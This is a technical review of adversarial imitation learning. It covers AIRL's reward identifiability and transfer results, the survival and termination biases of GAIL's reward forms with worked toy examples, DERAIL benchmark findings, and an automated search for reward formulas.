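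All these shaped rewards lead to the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from demonstrations which one the expert had. This is harmless in the original environment, but in a changed one, an f that takes only the state and action as input still includes the value of the state the action led to before the change.

Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states, here called a hub, a good room and a bad room. From the hub, the action "left" leads to the good room and "right" leads to the bad room, and neither action gives a reward. Returning to the hub gives a reward of +1 from the good room and −1 from the bad room. Rewards are not discounted. The best policy is to go left every time.

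Shaping this reward with Φ = 0 for the hub, 1 for the good room and −1 for the bad room moves each reward one step earlier, so going left gives +1, going right gives −1, and returning to the hub gives 0. The best policy is still to go left. Then the environment changes so that the two actions swap effects.

| First action | Dynamics | Leads to | True reward for the round trip | Shaped reward for the round trip |
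|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Original | Good room | +1 | +1 |
| Right | Original | Bad room | −1 | −1 |
| Left | Swapped | Bad room | −1 | +1 |
| Right | Swapped | Good room | +1 | −1 |

An agent trained on the shaped reward keeps going left and loses 1 on every round trip, for ever.

From this example Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward which is right under all dynamics can depend only on the current state. The example proves this for rewards that depend on the action, but the conclusion goes too far in also ruling out rewards that depend on the next state. The reward in the example fails because it gives each action the value of the state that action led to before the swap. If a program instead computed the shaping term from the room that the agent actually enters, the reward for left would be −1 after the swap and the agent would correctly go right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021),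 in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that without an entropy bonus, shaping of this kind preserves the best policy in every environment.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL's full version gives the shaping its own network:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Ideally, h absorbs the expert's value function V, which depends on the old environment, and g keeps the reward. After training, one discards h and trains new agents on g alone. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that g alone would not be enough during training, because f has to represent the advantage function, which differs between actions even if the true reward depends only on the state.

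Whether g really ends up as the reward depends on whether the split is unique. At the optimum,

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

for every possible move from s to s′. Let Δ be the error in h, so that Δ = h − V. Rearranging gives

γΔ(s′) = r(s) − g(s) + Δ(s).

The right side does not depend on s′, so Δ must be the same for all states that the agent can reach from s in one step. Fu and colleagues call two such states linked, and they also count two states as linked if a chain of links connects them. If all states are linked to each other, Δ is a constant c everywhere. Then h = V + c and g = r + (1−γ)c, which is the true reward up to a constant.

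The theorem thus requires deterministic dynamics, linked states, a training run that reaches the optimum, and a true reward that depends only on the state. If g may also depend on the action, h can be any function, because g can change to offset it.

The hub and its two rooms violate the linking condition, since no state leads in one step both to the hub and to a room. The true reward is 0 in the hub, +1 in the good room and −1 in the bad room. Adding 5 in the hub and subtracting 5 in both rooms gives 5, −4 and −6. Every round trip still earns the same total as before, so the expert would behave identically. But an agent trained on these rewards in a building where it can stay in the hub would never leave. If the expert could have stayed in the hub, all three states would have been linked and its behaviour would have ruled these rewards out.

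Fu and colleagues first tested the split in small random environments with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward of 1 for taking any action in one state. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but a shaped advantage function when g also depended on the action. When they then trained new policies under newly drawn dynamics, the state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the state-action reward led to a policy only marginally better than acting at random.

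### The maze and the ant

The two larger experiments use simulated bodies with continuous movement. In both, Fu and colleagues trained an expert on a hand-written reward, hid that reward from the learning algorithm, and learned a new reward from the expert's demonstrations. They then trained a fresh policy on the learned reward in a changed environment.

In the maze, a point mass has to reach a goal behind a wall. The way around the wall is on the left during training and on the right in the test, so an agent that repeats its old route runs into the wall.

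The ant is a four-legged robot that has to run forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs, so the old gait no longer works.

The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | What moved to the new environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action | Learned reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only | Learned reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
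| AIRL, state-action | Learned reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only | Learned reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL | Trained policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Hand-written reward | True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward worked almost as well as the true one. The state-action reward encouraged the agent to take the route that the wall now blocked, and did slightly worse than running GAIL's old policy. The disabled ant trained on the state-only reward scored about two fifths as much as one trained on the true reward, but it moved in a new way. The intact ant had run sideways, while the disabled one turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. With every other learned reward, and with GAIL's policy, the ant did not move forwards at all.

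The comparison between the two AIRL rows is the most informative, because they differ mainly in whether the reward term takes the action as an input. The comparison with GAN-GCL is harder to interpret, because AIRL's reward term was linear while GAN-GCL used a two-layer network, and GAN-GCL had also failed at plain imitation. Fu and colleagues do not report the spread across the five runs, though the gaps in the maze and on the ant are large.

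Restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's scores in ordinary imitation tests, where the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version and 1,811 for the expert. The gap was smaller on the intact ant, where the state-only version scored 1,089 and the state-action version 1,239. A state-only reward cannot depend on the action taken, so it cannot, for example, include the penalty for effort that is common in hand-written rewards for robots.

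### What the GAIL row measured

Fu and colleagues did not test whether GAIL's reward can be re-optimised after a change in the environment, although they write that it cannot, "as we illustrate below". The row for GAIL, which they label "policy transfer", gives the score of the finished GAIL policy when it runs unchanged in the new maze or the new body. They did not train a new policy on GAIL's discriminator. The scores of −29.9 and −58.8 therefore show only how badly a copied policy copes with the changes.

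The main argument against the discriminator is instead that it outputs one half everywhere at the optimum. This doesn't quite fit these experiments, because Fu and colleagues used an entropy weight of 1.0 in the maze and 0.1 on the ant. In the earlier one-state calculation with a weight of one, GAIL's score kept half of the difference in log π_E between the two actions. GAIL's discriminator in the maze may well have contained a usable signal too.

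GAIL's discriminator would have contained a fraction of the expert's advantage function, mixed with the network's errors. The closest thing Fu and colleagues tested was the state-action AIRL reward, which failed in both changed environments. GAIL's discriminator would therefore probably have failed too, but for a different reason from the one they give. To separate the two reasons, they would have needed to train a new policy on the frozen discriminator twice, once in the original maze and once in the shifted one. A flat score would fail in both mazes, while a score entangled with the original maze's dynamics could work in that maze and fail in the shifted one.

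### Disputes over what AIRL recovers

Later researchers questioned AIRL's own claims, beginning with how much anyone can learn about a reward from one expert in one environment. In the random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, a state-action reward consists of 64 numbers. The expert's policy provides only 48 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to one, so 16 remain undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that for any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward fits both those values and the policy. More demonstrations would not determine the state values, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy.

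The state-only restriction removes most of this freedom, but Cao and colleagues found the linking condition imprecise about the role of actions. In an environment with only one action, where any state can follow any other, all the states are linked, yet watching an expert who has no choices reveals nothing about the reward. Cao and colleagues confirmed that linking is necessary and sufficient for deterministic dynamics. They proved the same result for random dynamics if each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states.

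Kang shows that the restriction to deterministic dynamics, which Fu and colleagues presented as a simplification, matters. The expert's log π_E(a|s) does not depend on which next state follows, but γh(s′) does, so in a random environment AIRL's f may be unable to take the required form. Replacing h(s′) with its average over next states, as one later variant of AIRL does, fixes this problem but leaves the reward ambiguous, because two different versions of h can have the same average under every available action, and each comes with a different g. Kang also points out that, at its ideal end point, all AIRL learns from the data is the expert's action probabilities, which could be estimated directly, so the rest of the recovered reward comes from the assumptions.

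Other researchers reported that AIRL transferred poorly in practice. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the reinforcement learning algorithm used with AIRL rather than to AIRL itself. They compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's data, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus. They tested five transfers with five random seeds each: the original maze and ant tasks, two harder mazes, and an ant with legs twice as long. In all five, new policies trained with SAC on a reward learned with PPO performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly.

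They also took the learned reward from six points late in training and found that all six worked. In GAIL, by contrast, the score for the same behaviour changes from round to round.

Their explanation is less secure than their results. In the first paper, they attribute SAC's failure to its entropy bonus, which adds a term containing the old policy to the recovered reward. That derivation assumes an expert who does not seek entropy, whereas AIRL's theory assumes one who does. A follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), attributes the same failure to the extra variance from reusing old data. Switching from PPO to SAC changes both the entropy bonus and the reuse of old data, so the experiments cannot show which explanation is correct.

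Both papers also replace the linking condition with a new one. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy, and I the identity matrix. They argue that, for a discount factor close to 1, AIRL recovers the reward if the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states. This condition is too weak. Suppose there are three rooms in a ring and two buttons, both of which move the agent to the next room. The rank of P − I is 2, as required, but we can't tell from the expert's choice of button which room it prefers. If one button later makes the agent stay where it is, a reward learned from this expert could lead it to stay in any of the three rooms. The original linking condition correctly excludes this case. The new condition does not, because P averages over the expert's actions and the information is in the differences between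 them.

The follow-up uses random matrix theory to show that the rank condition almost always holds when there are many states, and presents this as evidence that AIRL's framework is sound. This is weak evidence, because the condition does not guarantee recovery. The proof also assumes that every state can lead to every other with randomly drawn probabilities, with exceptions for a limited number of obstacles, whereas an agent in a maze can only move to nearby positions.

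A more promising answer is to observe experts in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two experts with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics, or different discount factors, can determine even a state-action reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the yes-or-no condition on the two environments with a measure of how different they are. If the environments are different enough, the learned reward transfers to any dynamics. With a single expert, their guarantee covers only small changes to the dynamics, and moving a wall to the other side of a maze is not a small change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for a wide class of models of expert behavior, a reward learned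 under one set of dynamics need not have the right optimal policies under any other. AIRL's theorem avoids this conclusion by assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

Demonstrations take more effort to collect in several environments than in one. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the algorithm select the environments in which to collect them. It first cycles through all the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks those that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. The researchers prove a bound on how many demonstrations the method needs for transfer to any dynamics, and it required significantly fewer in their experiments.

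### Two separate obstacles

A discriminator's score can fail as a reward because it goes flat or because it is entangled with the dynamics, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. State-action AIRL fixes the flatness, since its f still distinguishes good actions from bad ones when the imitator has matched the expert, but it scored −31.2 in the shifted maze. Giving GAIL's discriminator only the states would not stop its score from going flat once the imitator visited each state as often as the expert. The reward that scored −8.82 needed both the imitator's probabilities built into the classifier and a separate reward term that depends only on the state.

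## A hopping robot trained on a discriminator that always answers one half

An agent can learn quite a lot from a constant discriminator score if episodes can end early, but nothing if every episode has the same length. Kostrikov and colleagues found this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They fixed the output of an untrained GAIL discriminator at 0.5 for every state-action pair and used the positive form of the reward, which gave the agent a constant 0.693 per step. Without seeing any demonstrations, the agent reached a return of about 1,000 on the hand-written reward, roughly a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning.

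A score of about 1,000 is what one would expect if the robot had learned to stay upright and little else, though Kostrikov and colleagues do not describe how it moved. According to Gymnasium's documentation for *Hopper*, the robot earns one point for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. The episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which ends it early. A robot that stands still for the whole episode therefore earns about 1,000 points. The expert in Ho and Ermon's experiments averaged 3,571. If it stayed up for all 1,000 steps, the other 2,571 points came from moving forwards at about 2.6 metres per second.

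The constant reward's win over behavioural cloning is less impressive than it sounds, because Kostrikov and colleagues made the task harder by keeping only every twentieth step of the demonstrations, as Ho and Ermon had done. They note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it is given complete recordings. On Ho and Ermon's thinned recordings, cloning scored 51 with four demonstrations, 1,026 with eleven and 3,384 with twenty-five, so the constant reward does about as well as cloning with eleven demonstrations. GAIL scored 3,614 with only four, so a discriminator that keeps learning alongside the imitator clearly adds a great deal that a constant does not.

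When GAIL training ends ideally, the discriminator gives the same reward as an untrained one on the state-action pairs that the expert visits. A new agent could learn to stand from either.

### What a constant is worth

An agent that receives a reward of c at every step, in an episode that ends after n steps, collects a return of

c · (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and D fixed at one half, the three reward forms give these returns:

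| Episode ends after | Positive form (+0.693 per step) | Negative form (−0.693 per step) | Log-odds form (0 per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 6.63 | −6.63 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 43.9 | −43.9 | 0 |
| 1,000 steps | 69.3 | −69.3 | 0 |
| Never | 69.3 | −69.3 | 0 |

Under the positive form, a longer episode always has a higher return, which produces survival bias. Under the negative form, a shorter episode always has a higher return, which produces termination bias. Neither bias depends on what the expert did. The size of the constant doesn't change either ranking. For example, a reward of 0.1 per step would shrink every return in the second column by the same factor, so the longest episode would still have the highest return.

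A constant reward can teach the robot to balance, but all the information about balance comes from the rule that ends the episode when the robot falls. The learning algorithm estimates the future return from each state, and that return is zero after a fall. States from which the robot usually falls within a few steps therefore get low estimates, while states in which it is well balanced get estimates closer to 69.3. The agent comes to prefer actions that lead to states with higher estimates.

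Constant rewards do not always work in practice. Dsouza (2022) tried several in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, a project covering grid worlds and simulated robots, but could not get agents to learn from them. Dsouza suggests that learning from images, too little tuning or the choice of discount factor may have been to blame.

The log-odds reward is zero at D = 1/2, but it is negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the clumsy imitator from the expert. If D is 0.1 for the imitator's pairs, the reward is −2.20 per step. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained this way commonly learn to end episodes early to avoid the penalty instead of learning to imitate.

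Robot designers use this effect deliberately. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) uses a hand-written reward that penalizes joint torque, and it ends an episode when the robot's head or torso touches the ground. It adds a survival reward to discourage early termination at the start of training. *HuMBLE* (2026), on robot locomotion, adds a constant at every step for the same purpose and to keep the total reward positive. GAIL's positive form includes a survival reward even if the programmer did not intend one.

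The bias can be strong enough to override the demonstrations. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests for it with two tiny tasks in which the agent can go back and forth between two states until ten steps are up, or leave for a terminal state. Each step gives a true reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so it is best to stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it is best to leave. Freire, Gleave and colleagues trained three publicly available implementations of GAIL on 500,000 steps of demonstrations from an optimal expert, using 15 random seeds for each implementation.

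The implementations from the imitation and Stable Baselines libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than a random policy on EarlyTerm−. The third implementation, by Justin Fu, did the opposite. A researcher who used only one of the two tasks would have concluded that some of these implementations imitate perfectly and others are broken.

### Why the theory does not reveal the problem

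Ho and Ermon's proofs concern episodes that never end. Each step t then adds γ^t to a policy's total occupancy, so the total over all state-action pairs is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) for every policy. At γ = 0.99 this total is 100, so adding a constant c to the reward adds 100c to every policy's return and leaves their order unchanged. GAIL's regulariser requires every cost to be negative, which makes every reward positive. This requirement is harmless when episodes never end, because subtracting a constant can make any bounded cost function negative without changing which policy is best.

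The same is true when all episodes last exactly T steps. Every policy then has a total occupancy of (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), and a constant again adds the same amount to each return.

In Hopper, a robot that falls after ten steps has a total occupancy of 9.56. To fit the theory, the program would have to treat the time after the fall as further steps with their own reward. If those steps also gave 0.693, they would add 62.7 to the 6.63 the robot had already received, and falling and staying up would both be worth 69.3. Most programs give zero after a fall, which is less than the positive form gives at any other time. Kostrikov and colleagues correct this by learning a reward for the period after the fall as well.

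### What the end of an episode reveals about the task

Survival bias helps in Hopper only because the designers chose to end the episode when the robot does something bad. The bias itself comes from the reward formula, and an algorithm without it can still use the information that the termination rule provides about which behavior is bad.

The maintainers of the imitation library therefore consider the absorbing-state correction a partial answer, since it ensures only that all algorithms can exploit the leak equally well. Without it, an algorithm whose bias suits the task can beat an unbiased one, and apparent differences between algorithms may be illusory. The maintainers also think that success on CartPole or MountainCar, where the sign of the reward is enough, predicts very little about tasks without such a helpful termination rule. Hopper is a little harder, since the right sign brought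 Kostrikov and colleagues' agent only a third of the expert's return.

The same leak also occurs in training without demonstrations. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents to seek out situations whose outcome they could not predict. They note that in some Atari games, including Breakout, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score, because longer games bring more points. To measure what curiosity alone could do, they hid the end-of-episode signal, so that dying only returned the agent to the start of the game. The agents still tended to avoid dying, since they had seen the opening many times and it offered little to be curious about. The agents in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also could not see the loss of lives or the ends of episodes. When a program stood in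 for the human judges, it replaced the end of an episode with a penalty in every game except Pong, and the agent had to learn that penalty from the feedback.

The imitation library's default refusal of variable-length episodes applies to AIRL and to a method that learns from human preferences, as well as to GAIL. Behavioural cloning is exempt, as is DAgger, a method that asks the expert for the right action in states the learner has reached. Both learn from individual transitions and so cannot exploit the length of an episode. Users can override the check with a setting, and the documentation describes three situations in which this may be appropriate:

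- The user wants to study the bias itself, for instance by comparing variable and fixed lengths.
- The user is running software tests to check that the algorithms still work on such environments.
- The termination rule is trivial compared with the task. For example, an episode might end when a robot falls over, while the behaviour to be learned is solving a Rubik's cube. The leak still helps, so the user should disclose it prominently.

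The maintainers do not officially support the setting and will not tune their algorithms for it, because they do not regard better results there as real progress.

Variable-length episodes have advantages too. According to the documentation, ending an episode once its outcome is settled speeds up reinforcement learning, since more of the data comes from steps at which the agent's actions still matter. Dsouza points out that if a fixed-length episode continues after the agent has reached its goal, it is unclear what the agent should do next.

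GAIL can learn Hopper even when the end of an episode leaks no information about the task. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of test environments that remove such side channels, including episode boundaries and scores displayed on the screen. *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) tested GAIL on the seals version of Hopper, in which the simulation continues after the robot falls. Over five training runs, GAIL averaged 2,671, compared with 2,631 for the expert and −60 for a random policy. A constant reward would give an agent no incentive to stand up in this version, so the agent must have learned from GAIL's changing score.

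### Testing a frozen discriminator when falling ends the episode

Suppose a researcher freezes a GAIL discriminator, trains a new Hopper agent on the positive form of its score, and gets a return of 1,000. This result isn't evidence that the discriminator learned anything, because an agent trained with an untrained discriminator does as well. A return of 3,000 would be better evidence, since an agent cannot reach it by standing still. The useful baseline is therefore an agent trained with the same algorithm on a constant reward of the same sign, and only a return above that baseline is evidence that the discriminator learned something useful.

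A constant reward can also appear to pass the other tests of reusability. If the researcher shortens the robot's leg but keeps the termination rule, a new agent can still learn to stand, so the reward seems to transfer to changed dynamics. If the researcher judges recorded runs by summing the frozen score over each one, a constant 0.693 gives 693 to a run of 1,000 steps and about 35 to a run that ends in a fall after 50. The better run ranks higher only because it has more steps. If the score were averaged per step, both runs would score 0.693.

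The negative form can cause the opposite mistake. A discriminator might correctly classify upright movement as the expert's and give it a D of 0.9. The negative form still gives each such step a reward of −0.105, which adds up to −10.5 for staying up for ever. A new agent gets a higher total by falling straight away, unless the movements that lead to a fall add up to less than −10.5. The agent's poor return would then be due to the choice of formula, even though the discriminator distinguished good movement from bad.

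## A three-state loop in which the reward formula pays for delay

A constant score favours long episodes because every step adds reward under the positive form. A discriminator that has learned correctly from demonstrations can also favour long episodes, as Kostrikov and colleagues show in an environment small enough to work out by hand.

The environment has two ordinary states and a goal that ends the episode. From state 1, the only action leads to state 2. From state 2, the agent can move to the goal or step back to state 1. The expert goes from 1 to 2 to the goal, which takes two steps. Another policy, called the loop, steps back once before finishing, which takes four steps.

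### What the loop earns

Suppose the current imitator follows the loop, and the discriminator trains on equal numbers of state-action pairs from the expert and the imitator. The best discriminator's D for a step is that step's share of the expert's pairs, divided by the sum of its shares of the expert's and the imitator's pairs.

| Step | Share of expert's pairs | Share of loop's pairs | D | Positive form |
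|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

These scores are sensible. The step back gets the lowest possible value and finishing gets the highest of the three. But with a discount factor of 0.99 the returns are

expert: 0.693 + 0.99 · 1.099 = 1.78

loop: 0.693 + 0.99 · 0 + 0.99² · 0.693 + 0.99³ · 1.099 = 2.44.

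The step back has no penalty, and it lets the agent collect the reward for the first step a second time. The only drawback is that the reward for finishing arrives two steps later, which lowers it by about 0.02.

(Kostrikov and colleagues print the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms are 2.3 times as large. The change multiplies both returns by the same factor, so the loop wins either way.)

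Subtracting one return from the other shows that the expert's route has the higher return only if the reward for the first step is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for finishing, or about 2% of it at γ = 0.99. In this example, the first step's reward is 63% of the reward for finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that GAIL with the positive form can converge to the expert only for certain task-dependent discount factors. Here γ would have to be below about 0.73, which would discount a reward ten steps away to less than 5% of its value.

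They also point out that Andrew Ng and colleagues had already described this kind of behaviour in their 1999 paper on shaping. Without discounting, a shaping reward sums to zero around any closed loop, so an agent gains nothing by going in circles, whereas the positive form of the reward adds 0.693 per lap.

Retraining the discriminator on the imitator's new behavior hardly corrects this. However many laps the imitator makes, half its steps are from 1 to 2, so D for that step stays at 1/2. The step back already has a D of 0, and the positive form of the reward cannot go below zero. Only the reward for finishing changes. After n extra laps it is log(n + 2), and at γ = 0.99 it would have to exceed 34.5 before finishing earned more reward than another lap, which would take roughly 10¹⁵ laps.

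The result is less extreme if the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of episodes instead of equal numbers of pairs. A looping imitator then contributes more first steps than the expert, and D for those steps falls with every lap. One extra lap still has a higher return than the expert's route, 1.48 compared with 1.09, and further laps keep increasing the return until about 70.

### The expert's route under its own discriminator

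GAIL is supposed to end with an imitator that behaves like the expert. If training reaches that point, both of the expert's steps have a D of 1/2 and a reward of 0.693. Neither the expert nor the imitator ever steps back from state 2 to state 1, so the data do not determine D for that step. We assume it is 0, the value least favourable to the loop.

The expert's route then returns 0.693 · (1 + 0.99) = 1.38. The loop returns 0.693 · (1 + 0.99² + 0.99³) = 2.05. An agent that circles forever collects 34.8.

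The expert's behaviour is therefore not the best response to its corresponding discriminator. During GAIL's training, a perfect imitator would not stay perfect, because the next policy update would push it towards stepping back. The consequence is worse for reuse, because a new agent trained in the same environment on the positive form of the reward, with this discriminator frozen, would learn to avoid the goal even if the discriminator contained no errors.

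With equal rewards on the two steps, whatever their size, the expert's route wins only if γ is below 0.618.

### The negative form in a task about surviving

On this map, the other two forms score the expert's route above the loop. These figures use the table's values, except that D for the step back is 0.01 instead of 0 to keep the numbers finite. The negative form gives −1.09 for the expert and −6.33 for the loop, and the log-odds form gives 0.69 and −3.88. This map suits the negative form, though, because that form favours short episodes in any case.

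If the terminal state on the same map is instead a pit, the expert moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 until ten steps are up. Once the imitator matches the expert, D is 1/2 for both moves, so the negative form gives −0.693 per step and a return of −6.63 over the ten steps.

An agent that jumps into the pit at the first opportunity takes only two steps. The first gives −0.693. The reward for the jump depends on D, which the data don't determine for that action because neither side ever jumps. If D is 0.01, the jump gives −4.61 and the whole episode returns −5.25, so jumping beats surviving. Surviving is better only if D for the jump is below 0.0025. If the expert survives for 1,000 steps instead of ten, D has to be below 10⁻³⁰.

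In theory the discriminator could reach such values, because once the imitator starts jumping, the best D for a jump is exactly 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A neural network trained on samples rarely produces an output that extreme. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained on the negative form do collapse in environments where the true reward includes a bonus for surviving.

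### Why the log-odds form starts out negative

The log-odds form can take either sign, but its rewards are mostly negative early in training. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* calls such forms unbiased and able to overcome both survival and termination bias. This is true of the rewards the formula can produce, but not necessarily of those the agent receives at that stage.

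The reason is that the agent collects rewards on the pairs it visits itself, and a bad imitator spends much of its time on pairs that the expert rarely visits. Write p_E and p_π for the two sides' shares of visits. With the best discriminator, the average log-odds reward over the imitator's own pairs is

Σ p_π · log(p_E / p_π) = −KL(p_π ‖ p_E).

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the imitator matches the expert. In the earlier example, where the expert picks action A 90% of the time, an imitator that picks A half the time gets an average of −0.51 per step. At 80% the average is −0.04, and at 95% it is −0.02. Single pairs can still have positive rewards, but an imitator far from the expert gets a negative average reward per step.

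An imitator that ends episodes early to stop these losses may still recover. Ending early produces state-action pairs that are absent from the expert's data, so their score should fall, and after a few more rounds ending the episode may become worse than continuing. By then, however, the agent may have little experience of the later parts of an episode.

Chirra and colleagues measured the log-odds during training on a miniature version of Space Invaders. A large fraction of the values for pairs the imitator visited lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2. They trained these imitators with other reward formulas, but under the log-odds formula these values would have been the rewards.

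Chirra and colleagues' comparison of formulas supports the same conclusion. On simulated robots with episodes of fixed length, the log-odds form did slightly better than GAIL's positive form. Both the log-odds and the negative form did poorly on MinAtar, the set of miniature Atari games that includes this Space Invaders, where episodes can end early. They think this is probably because mostly negative rewards encourage agents to end the game.

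Results for three other formulas in the same paper strengthen this explanation. The formulas come from the Pearson, squared Hellinger and total variation measures of mismatch, and each is positive where the expert visits a pair more often than the imitator and negative where the expert visits it less often. On the games Asterix and Breakout, imitators trained with these formulas all scored between −0.03 and −0.01, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1. On the robots, most scores were above 0.5, and squared Hellinger reached 0.98 on a walking robot.

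### Two tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward

Freire and colleagues use the map from Kostrikov and colleagues in their ten-step early-termination tasks. Every step has a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the demonstrations in EarlyTerm− show the same two-step route that the expert takes in the example above.

The imitation and Stable Baselines versions of GAIL did worse than random on this task, and Justin Fu's version did worse than random in EarlyTerm+. A shortage of data cannot explain these failures, because each run had half a million steps of demonstrations and half a million of practice in an environment with three states. Freire and colleagues kept most settings at their defaults and did no tuning.

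In EarlyTerm−, a policy that never leaves does much worse than a random one. It scores −10, while a policy that chooses at random leaves half the time whenever it can and scores −3.875 on average. The expert scores −2. Freire and colleagues rescale scores so that random is 0 and the expert is 1, which puts the policy that never leaves at about −3.3, but they raise any score below −1 to −1 to keep the tasks comparable.

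In one of the three implementations, imitation, the bias appears to come from the current GAIL code, which computes the positive form of the reward, −log(1−D). A comment in the code derives this from Ho and Ermon's cost, allowing for their reversed labels. Freire and colleagues used the 2020 version of the library, so the match with their results is strong evidence but not quite proof. The current code also returns the same function as both the training reward and the test reward, so a user who trains a new agent on the test reward gets the survival bias too.

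For the other two implementations, Freire and colleagues inferred the sign of the bias from the agents' behaviour. The results for Stable Baselines match the positive form. Fu's implementation behaves as if its rewards were negative, which could result from either the negative form or an early drift of the log-odds form.

Another algorithm in the same tests shows how much performance depends on the reward's sign alone. It learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of short recordings, and the version Freire and colleagues tested compares only recordings of equal length. In these tasks, such recordings always have equal true reward, so the comparisons contain no information and the learned reward stays at its random starting values. Some runs still reached the expert's score, and others did no better than chance.

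### Searching for a better formula automatically

Chirra and colleagues had a computer search for a better reward formula and called the result Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL). The search started from four known formulas, including the three used here. In each generation, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) received pairs of formulas with their scores and wrote a new formula for each pair as a short piece of code. The program then trained an imitator with each new formula and measured how far the imitator's behaviour was from the expert's. The ten best formulas went on to the next generation. The search tried 200 formulas in three hours, all on the miniature Space Invaders.

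The winner, written in terms of the log-odds x, is

r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1).

Since sigmoid(x) is D, this simplifies to D³ / (D² + (1−D)²). It rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

| Log-odds | D | Positive form | Discovered formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.313 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.313 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.127 | 0.865 |

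The largest relative difference is at the bottom of the range. At log-odds around −2, which Chirra and colleagues found to be typical of random behaviour, the positive form's reward is still 18% of its value at D = 1/2, while the discovered formula's is less than 1%. They believe that this near-zero reward removes noise and that the upper limit of 1 also steadies training. To test the first explanation, they compared the formula with each of its two factors used alone. Both factors also lie between 0 and 1 but give more reward for bad behaviour, and both did worse.

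On Space Invaders, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert's behaviour by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the return by 12.5%. It also did better than GAIL on games and robots not used in the search, scoring 0.66 against 0.52 on Asterix and 1.01 against 0.85 on Breakout. On the robots it had the highest average of all the formulas, though the log-odds form had a slightly higher median. The advantage depends on how the programmer restrains the discriminator. Across the three games, DAIL beat GAIL under three of five settings, in one of them by 0.80 to 0.32, but with an unrestrained discriminator GAIL scored 0.85 and DAIL 0.80.

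The discovered formula is never negative, so it keeps the survival bias. In the three-state example, when the imitator follows the loop, the formula gives a reward of 0.25 for the first step and 0.533 for finishing. The expert's route then returns 0.78 and the loop 1.01. When the imitator matches the expert, the expert's route returns 0.50 and the loop 0.74. The formula's upper limit of 1 makes the problem permanent, because at γ = 0.99 the reward for finishing would have to exceed 12.4 before another lap stopped increasing the return.

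This bias probably survived the search because of the choice of environment. In Space Invaders the game ends when the player dies, so a formula that favours long games has an advantage. Chirra and colleagues list the five best formulas from each of three searches, two on Space Invaders and one on Breakout, where staying alive also brings points. Thirteen of the fifteen never go below zero, and the other two never fall below −0.04. None of the tasks they tested DAIL on rewards an agent for ending the episode quickly.

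The search also judged each formula only by how well an imitator learned from it while the discriminator kept training. When the imitator matches the expert, the discovered formula gives a reward of 0.25 for every pair they visit, and a new agent can learn no more about the expert's goal from that reward than from GAIL's 0.693.

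## Discriminator-Actor-Critic: learning a reward for the time after an episode ends

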